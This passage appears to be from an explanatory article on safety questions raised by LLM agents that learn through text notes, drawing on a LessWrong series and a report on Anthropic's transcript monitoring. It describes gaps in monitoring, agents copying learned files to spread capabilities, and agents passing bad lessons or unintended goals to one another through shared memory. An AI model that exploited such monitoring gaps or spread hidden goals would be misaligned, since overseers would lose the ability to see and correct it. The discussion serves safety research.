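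But readable notes help only if someone reads them. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and only about 50 of the most urgent go to people. Notes from thousands of agents would likewise be read mostly by other AI systems. Even an accurate note may leave out why the agent did something.

One clear disadvantage of text is that it is easy to copy. An agent could pass on everything it had learned by copying a few files, without access to the weights. Agents that share a notebook can also pass bad lessons or unintended goals to one another. The LessWrong series describes shared memories that people can't read as more worrying, because nobody could see a bad lesson spreading.

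How long developers will rely on text-based learning depends partly on how well it works. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* warns that agents limited to text might lose out to agents that also learn by changing their weights. Another post in the series, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, therefore favours research that makes text-based learning more attractive. The series suggests that text may be enough for most white-collar work, but that the hardest research may need weight changes with no fixed limit. It also suggests that companies could plausibly keep agents that learn this way mostly for internal use and release only tested snapshots. In that case, the agents whose memory is hardest to inspect would be doing research inside the companies.
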